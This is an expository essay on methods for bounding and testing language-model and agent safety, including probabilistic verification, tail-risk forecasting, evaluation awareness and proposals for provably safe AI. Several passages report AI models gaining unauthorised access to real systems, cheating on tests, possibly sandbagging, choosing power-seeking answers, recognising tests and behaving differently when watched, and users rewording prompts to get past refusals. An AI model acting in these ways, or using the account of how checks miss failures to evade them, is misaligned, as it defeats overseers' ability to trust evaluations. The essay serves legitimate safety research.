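These limits hold whenever the tool stops, because every possible reply belongs to one of the three totals. Nothing that follows "rm" can make the reply acceptable, so the tool can immediately count the whole 0.12 as violating. Doing the same for another forbidden command saves three runs and raises the lower limit from 0.09 to 0.17.

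### When to enumerate and when to sample

Suppose that on another prompt the tool stops with 62% of the probability on replies that satisfy the property, 3% on replies that violate it and 35% unexplored. The probability of a violation is then certainly between 3% and 38%. A tester who samples 1,000 replies and sees 30 violations can say with 95% confidence that it is roughly between 2% and 4%. The tester's range is more useful for most purposes, even though sampling gives a wrong range about one time in twenty.

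Sampling is more efficient for free-form text because the unexplored share shrinks slowly. For insecure code written by the smallest model in the study, this share averaged 39% after about 220 runs per prompt, 25% after 1,160 and 15% after 6,100. If the trend continued, reducing it to 1% would take around 100 million runs. With sampling, 300 replies without a violation are enough, by the 3/p rule, to claim a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, these replies take at most 9,600 runs.

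Enumeration is the better choice when replies are short and the model strongly prefers a few of them, as with a yes-or-no decision or a simple command. When the task was to complete an email address, BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt and left at most about 4% unexplored on average. Its answer also doesn't depend on random sampling, so a buyer can recompute a developer's figures. The two sets of figures may still not match exactly, because rounding can make the server that runs the model return slightly different probabilities each time. The same problem affects proofs about image classifiers.

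Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three properties. A reply must not contain any of 3,294 real email addresses from the Enron company's files, must not match a set of rules for insecure code, and must not score 0.5 or more on a toxicity classifier. Each of the 300 prompts per property combined a request with instructions designed to bring out the bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the tool proved that more than 10% of replies violate the property, as safe if it proved that at most 10% do, and as open otherwise. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts:

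| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

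The size of the model is not an obstacle, because the tool does not examine the model's internals. The 70-billion-parameter model needed two graphics processors instead of one, but no more runs. Reply length is the main constraint. The study cut replies off after 16 or 32 tokens, so it would miss a reply that turns toxic in its third sentence. Even with replies this short, almost half of the results for code are undecided.

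In the headline comparison, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky for toxicity as a verifier based on sampling. This makes sampling look worse than it is, because that verifier adds up the probabilities of the different replies it has drawn and ignores how often violations occur. For Gemma-3-12B, at least 68% of replies were toxic on average, so ten replies would typically include about seven toxic ones. A prompt with a violation rate of only 10% would produce seven or more about nine times in a million, so ten replies would convince almost anyone that the true rate is above 10%. Drawing ten replies takes at most 320 runs, while BEAVER used 595 on average.

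A tester can also combine the two methods by sampling prompts and enumerating the replies to each one. The researchers used this combination to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts about email addresses are risky for each of the five models.

Reasoning models need a similar combination, because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and no tool can enumerate every chain. The researchers sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and enumerated only the answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 80 of the 164 chains whose draft code passed the security rules led to an answer that the tool certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line, not because the model's answer contradicted its reasoning.

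In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search only for harmful replies. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless replies and use the difference to choose which branches to explore. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less, but the bound stays correct. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found no harmful replies, while the guided search almost always proved that the probability of one was above zero. But the proven minimum was at most about one in a million, and often far lower. Since a language model gives nearly every text some probability, such a small bound is of little use for judging the risk. The replies the search finds are more useful. In one case, it found a token that the model rarely chose but that led to harmful replies when it did.

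### Replacing the language model with an automaton

These tools analyse the real model. The alternative is to build a simpler model that existing methods can analyse, such as a weighted automaton. The automaton has a fixed number of states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a certain weight. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives a number for the whole text, such as its probability.

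Agarwal and colleagues show how to derive an automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer. They make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a length limit. Each cell holds the transformer's output for that beginning and ending joined together. They then compress the table using standard linear algebra. If the table is regular enough, a small automaton reproduces it exactly. Otherwise, the automaton's error has a bound that depends on how much information the compression lost.

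The automaton approximates the transformer but doesn't over-approximate it, so it may give a harmful text a lower probability than the transformer does. An engineer could use the error bound as a safety margin, but only for texts within the length limit, which has to be tiny. Even if beginnings and endings have just two tokens each, a vocabulary of 150,000 requires a table with about 5 × 10^20 cells. Agarwal and colleagues hope that random sampling of the table or special properties of attention will reduce the work, but they haven't yet tried the method on a real transformer.

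### Models of an agent's steps

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Modelling the order of its actions, without the exact words, is often enough. Engineers can record many runs, sort every moment into one of a few states, and count how often each state follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

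Suppose a customer-service agent must check a customer's identity before paying a refund. In the recorded runs, it starts by checking the identity 90% of the time and by looking up an order 10% of the time. After a lookup, it checks the identity in 95% of cases, looks up another order in 4% and pays the refund in 1%. The chance of a refund without a check is

0.1 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.001,

where the division accounts for repeated lookups. Engineers can do this calculation before they release the agent, and a monitor can repeat it during a run. Once the agent has looked up an order, the risk is about 1%, ten times as high as at the start, so the monitor might ask a person to approve the next step.

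Such a model only fits the recorded runs, and it isn't sound. It assigns zero probability to any step that never occurred in them. It also leaves out most of what the agent reads. A customer who writes that a colleague has already checked their identity could make the wrong refund much more likely without changing the model's state.

A workflow graph can be sound because it shows which steps the ordinary software around the language model permits, and the analysis assumes that the language model may choose any permitted step at any time. Holzmann recommended this approach for an unreliable optical fibre. If the software pays a refund only when it has a record of an identity check, no refund comes before a check, whatever the language model writes. The proof needs no probabilities or knowledge of the neural network. But it depends on the software blocking every other way to pay out money,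 and it doesn't show that the agent pays the right amount.

Both requirements are hard to meet in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. In one study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Checking an agent's whole plan before it starts would avoid some of this, if somebody can write the rules precisely. On one benchmark, only about a quarter to a third of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning notation had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues found no method that is sound, complete and scalable, captures what the requirements mean, and leaves the agent useful. They rate the evidence for most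 of the field's main findings as very weak, because each rests on one or two studies.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

None of these methods bases its results on an understanding of how the network reaches its answers. Even the guided search for harmful replies uses the network's internal activity only to decide where to look. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations that a trained network has learned, could supply that understanding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such knowledge to prove how accurate tiny transformers are at picking the largest of a few numbers.

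With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Trying them all gives the exact accuracy but is the longest proof. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies it to the output. For example, it might show for each of the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers that the larger one gets enough extra attention. But the proof then has to assume that the worst cases for different pairs occur together, even if no input combines them, so it proves a lower accuracy than the network has. Interval bound propagation loses precision for the same reason.

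Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. But trained weights contain small irregularities that have no simple explanation. A short proof must assume the worst case for each one, and the resulting errors compound from one step of the calculation to the next. The problem should get worse in deeper networks, so the method looks unpromising for a complete language model, although it might work for a small part of one.

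### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, no longer demands a proof. It wants estimates that are more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, especially for rare events. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^-18, and seeing it once would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each separately with about three million samples in total. This works only if the conditions are independent, and the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed how badly that assumption can fail. The Center responds that the estimate has to come from an analysis of the network's structure, which should reveal any dependence.

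The method that works best so far needs no samples. For example, if a neuron calculates ReLU(x) and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the neuron's average output as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Estimating this by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.006. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is also roughly normal and the same kind of formula applies. To improve the estimate, the method also tracks how the neurons vary together and how far their distributions depart from normal.

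Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, using simple networks with random weights and up to 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method also estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would almost certainly have contained no such event.

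The largest of these networks had fewer than a million weights, and none had been trained. The guarantee also covers only the average error over many random networks. Sampling gives a valid confidence interval for any fixed network, even one designed to mislead, provided the samples come from the right distribution. The new method has no such guarantee for trained networks, which are the ones that matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step, which is still to be done. The Center plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, but according to the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

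*Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work on transformers with one to four layers, gives some reason for caution. It reports that methods that analysed the network's internals beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that didn't. Unlike the random inputs in that work, users' requests to a language model don't follow a known formula, so however well researchers understand a network, they will still have to count how often people make each kind of request, such as for homework help or relationship advice.

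## Testing language models and agents

Nobody can yet calculate how a language model will respond to the mix of requests it gets, so developers test it on a sample. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 independent prompts, drawn from the same distribution as users' requests, and gets no harmful reply. By the 3/p rule, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests lead to harm. That may be fine for a company's internal help desk. But a model that answers a billion requests a day could give 300,000 harmful replies a day at that rate. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three billion test prompts with no harmful reply.

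The rule also needs prompts that resemble real use and don't depend on each other, a system that stays the same, and a reliable way to recognise failures. All of these conditions are harder to meet with language models.

### Prompts, settings and graders

Some users of a language model look for failures on purpose. They reword a refused request until the model complies, then publish the wording that worked. Sending the same prompt repeatedly can also work. A prompt that gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries will pass most tests, but someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard people try, and it can rise suddenly when a new trick spreads. A developer can estimate the rate for last month's users but can't use that estimate to predict next month's rate.

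Prompts in a benchmark also tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each. If the model treats all the rewordings of a scenario alike, the developer has really tested 100 prompts, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 10,000 prompts are worth about 920 independent ones.

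The system in use is rarely exactly the one that developers tested. Companies give a model new instructions, connect it to a search engine or let it read customers' email. Even during a test, the setting can differ from what the testers believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. These test versions also lacked the released models' safeguards against hacking, so the tests could overstate the risk from ordinary users.

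People can't read millions of replies, so another language model often grades them. A grader that misses failures weakens the limit, and one that raises false alarms creates a lot of work. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a million replies produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. For some properties, nobody can say how often the grader is wrong. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) contrasts the capital of France, which anyone can look up, with whether a reply is biased or appropriate, which evaluators may disagree about.

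Anthropic's search for the incidents shows how easily a check can miss something. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent, which found three incidents but overlooked a batch of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how many incidents the search misses. A search that misses a third of incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time.

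### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to contain

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 prompts can still learn from how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this closeness with the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. Testers can estimate p by sampling many replies to the same prompt. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, they can calculate p from the model's token probabilities.

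The method converts each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth worst produces a failure with probability 10^-6 and the worst with probability 10^-4. Going from the tenth worst prompt to the worst, which is ten times rarer, multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from -6 to -4. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts has an exponent of -2.67, or a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 has an exponent of -1.78, or about 1.7%. Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly reveal no failure, but among 100,000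 users, someone would probably send a prompt that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts per substance, and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the average error was less than two percentage points. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

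Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This probability is quick to compute, but it leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

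They also tried 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how often it chose answers that would, for example, increase its own power. The average forecast error was five percentage points. It rose to 14 points on the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast, those where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

The line is fitted to only ten points, and a small change in its slope changes the forecast considerably. If the exponent in the example shrank by a quarter each time instead of a third, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires a factor of a million. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false when users adapt.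 It is more useful for showing developers that a clean test is misleading than for showing that a model is safe.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses more efficient estimates for single prompts to make a similar forecast. For example, if one prompt in a million has a risk above some threshold, a million requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

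### Models that recognise tests

Every calculation so far assumes that a model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same prompt from a user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish evaluations from real use. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the aim was to get a useful answer or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

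The result is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each company's family, the newest model did best.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the general finding. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. The mix of transcripts also affects the results, because every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. The models often misclassified real use as a test. In one experiment, where a higher score meant more like a test, real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, those by GPT models 0.53 and those by Gemini models 0.60. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test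 might therefore behave well in much of real use too. However, the question itself may have made the models more likely to answer "test".

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they think about tests unprompted. On the second question, they cite evidence from models' written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, reports that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test, because it can do so without writing it down.

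Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. The classifier might only be detecting differences in writing style. Li and colleagues cite more worrying experiments, in which researchers changed the internal activity associated with recognising tests and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed too.

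During a test, a model may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. The testers had told Claude that the hacking exercises were simulated, so the break-ins don't show what it would have done if it had known the systems were real.

More samples don't remove this bias. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests of a certain kind, but recognises 99% of the tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in tests is then

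0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Ten thousand prompts would produce about one failure, and ten million would produce about 1,000. The larger test gives a very precise estimate that is still 100 times too low. A tester who knew the 99% could correct for it, but the recognition scores don't supply that number. It is probably highest for tests that offer the model a chance to do serious harm, because these are the hardest to make realistic.

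One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed deleting the last reply from a conversation and having a new model write it instead. Li and colleagues found that even after replacing the last nine messages, traces of the original author still affected whether models classified the conversation as real. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

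Tests can also mislead when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. The same problem arises when developers fix exactly the 3,000 cases in a reused test and leave similar ones broken. Testing on new cases works only if they differ enough from those in training.

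### Whether similar cases get similar treatment

Sifakis, who helped invent model checking, has a more basic objection to testing AI systems. Engineers limit the number of tests they need by relying on two assumptions. The first is consistency, which means that the system treats two situations alike if they are equivalent in everything that matters, so testing one is enough. The second is monotonicity, which means that a system that passes a hard test will pass an easier one of the same kind. For example, a car that copes with a crowded junction should also cope when half the other cars are gone.

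According to Sifakis, simulated driving agents satisfied neither assumption reliably. If that is generally true of AI, passing the worst case is no longer strong evidence that a system will pass the other cases. He adds that nobody has a meaningful measure of coverage for language, partly because people can word the same request in many ways. In a 2023 table comparing what tests can show about different systems, he wrote "No objective evidence" for ChatGPT.

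The experiments were about driving, but language models can be inconsistent too, as when a user gets past a refusal by rewording the request. The argument is strong against extrapolating from hand-picked cases, which most benchmarks contain, but much weaker against random sampling, which needs neither assumption. If a model fails on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 requests will include about ten failures, even if the model treats similar requests very differently. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also suggest that results across a large set of prompts can follow a regular pattern even when the result for a single prompt is unpredictable.

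Evaluations have been good at finding faults. METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating on its tests. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Setting an upper limit on what a model can do is harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to set one by running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. The tasks were too easy to give an upper limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at leading AI companies, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information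 from Anthropic. Harder tasks would help, but a limit based on them would still assume monotonicity, which here means that a model that fails the test tasks will also fail harder real ones.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

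*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

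A reader can accept the conclusion while doubting the methods behind it, because the capability argument can stand on its own. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever it intends, so it matters less whether it behaves differently in tests. The evidence about intentions adds little if the methods can't detect a problem. Suppose the methods would give a result of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 90% of the time when it is high. That result would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

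The capability argument has weaknesses too. It fails if a model hides what it can do, and it weakens as models improve. The tests behind it are also becoming too easy. According to the blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability no longer distinguish between strong models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The review followed a separate assessment with access to much more of Anthropic's internal data.

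## The proposal to prove advanced AI safe against a model of the world

METR's reviewers thought the models of July 2026 were safe mainly because of what they couldn't do. That argument gets weaker with every new model, and some researchers want to replace it with a calculation. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of dangerous AI systems to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, which they don't think tests alone can provide. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

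### World model, specification, verifier

The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification defines which changes are acceptable. A verifier calculates whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can check. The verifier can examine the whole AI in advance or each output as it arrives. If it examines each output, nobody has to understand the AI, because an output that fails the check never takes effect.

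Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Tests from templates with randomly varied details |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | The same search, also guided by the AI's internal states |
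| 6 | A random search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered when the search stops |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a full proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only the top three levels strong enough. Level 6 is weaker than it sounds, because a search that would eventually try everything provides no guarantee if someone stops it before then. As they concede in a footnote, level 10 adds little to level 9 when there is a formal proof, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no person could read. BEAVER's calculations for language models reach level 9, but only for one prompt and the first few words of the reply.

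The scale has no obvious place for random sampling from real use, which estimates a failure rate without covering the inputs or analysing the system. Dalrymple and colleagues accept elsewhere that such an estimate has some value, writing that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is too generous, since the 3/p rule requires three million failure-free miles for that claim.

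Every limit on the scale is relative to the world model, so a level 9 verifier can prove that the probability of failure is zero for a system that then fails. World models have their own scale. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can read, at level 3 human experts have checked all of it, and at level 4 there is a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The proofs about the braking car combined a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model, the network that generated the camera images. Quoting only the verifier's level would give a very misleading idea of how safe the car is.

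### The claim that proof is the only path

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining several methods, including ordinary testing. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can be sure of controlling. AGI is AI that can do most of what people can do.

The argument for the proposal has three steps. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way, and will use it if the AGI or its owner is malicious. People also can't rely on evidence short of proof, because such an opponent can fake evidence but can't prove a false theorem.

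They therefore want chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the chip's rules. AI may write the program and the proof but not the proof checker. They don't expect the most powerful deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would learn a skill as a network and then convert it into ordinary code. Machines that can do serious harm, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, would also require a proof before acting.

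The first step is correct for a computer and a precisely stated property, but "this program will not harm people" is a claim about people as well as the computer. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find, and a flaw may exist that no opponent can find. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That claim is strictly false for any computer with a password, because an intruder might guess the password. If the secret is a random 256-bit key, a machine trying a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years on average to guess it. Security engineers rightly accept this risk, even though no proof rules out a lucky guess.

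The second and third steps are stronger. An intelligent opponent does look for the cases that testers missed, so a low average failure rate gives little reassurance. When a model can detect that it is being tested, its test results are already a mild case of manufactured evidence. These points make proof very attractive wherever it is available, but they don't show that it is available for what people most want to know.

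Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company has to prove to experts that a drug is safe. But companies do that by testing the drug in clinical trials, not by deriving its safety from a model of the body.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that these guarantees won't arrive in time to matter. He accepts proofs about software, but gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

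He argues that for most of the dangers people worry about, a proof would need a model of human bodies, minds or societies. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the person. In 2022, the leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than that one, and the simulation would have to run for years. With misinformation, it isn't clear whom to simulate, because a chatbot's reply could reach anybody, and a genuine photo can mislead if someone presents it out of context.

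Even a perfect model needs data on the state of the world at the start. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of one dead person's whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Finally, a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one the proof describes. Somebody could have changed a chip or left a back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything.

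Dickson adds that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so we should already see some if they were practical. This argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that proofs are so much easier to produce. He also describes the proposal as a demand for failure rates of zero. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro much better than Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. The example of bridges supports both sides, because theory made bridges far safer, but engineers still estimate how often they fail rather than prove that they won't.

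In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro answered that the laws of physics that govern everyday life are completely known, so there is something to prove theorems about. A critic replied that someone who knew only those laws could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements at every level, from atoms to materials to machines, and choose different approximations for each job. The critic seems right about engineering practice. But even if Omohundro won this argument, he still wouldn't have his proof, because someone can know the laws that govern cells without knowing what is in a particular patient's cells.

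### Models that admit what they don't know

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the complaint about inaccurate models. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the real system is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose an AI adjusts a power grid once a second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then about 92% for a day and 55% for a week. To get 99% for a year, ε has to be about 3 × 10^-10. By the 3/p rule, justifying that number takes about 300 years of comparing the model with the grid every second without finding an error. The formula is correct, but applying it still requires measuring very rare failures.

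The problem gets worse if the AI chooses its actions by searching for the ones that score best in the model, because such a search tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about specifications, which can stop working once an AI optimises for them, but it also applies to world models. An ε measured during ordinary operation may be far too low for an AI that searches for unusual plans.

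One remedy is to mark the places where the model has too little data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. The paper presents a research agenda rather than a finished method. Delgrange says that existing methods for verifying an agent while it learns require an accurate model, require exact knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or don't work in large domains.

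Another remedy is to over-approximate human behaviour, as Holzmann did with his optical fibre. The model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with the half-second reaction time and the brakes from the earlier example, needs 15 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, in which time a pedestrian can move 4.5 metres. So the car can't be proved safe at that speed if anyone is within 4.5 metres of its path. If someone is within 1.5 metres, it can be proved safe only when stationary.

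No driver behaves like this, because people on the pavement rarely throw themselves in front of cars. How often they do has to be measured. Cautious models work well where caution does little harm, as in a chemical plant that can stop for an hour, but badly where the AI has to be useful among people.

The first of two further replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But an AI needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. People may also be unable to read the AI's internal world model. The second reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This is an advantage, since a regulator can argue with a written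 assumption. But some approaches need easier assumptions than others. Clinical trials need volunteers who resemble later patients, which is much easier to arrange than a simulation of 36 trillion cells.

### Checking the action and not the AI

Much of the disagreement goes away if the verifier only has to approve a particular action. Omohundro said in the LessWrong discussion that his main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. He wants an untrusted AI to deliver a design or action with a proof that it meets a stated goal, and a trusted program to check the proof, so that the AI's intentions and size don't matter.

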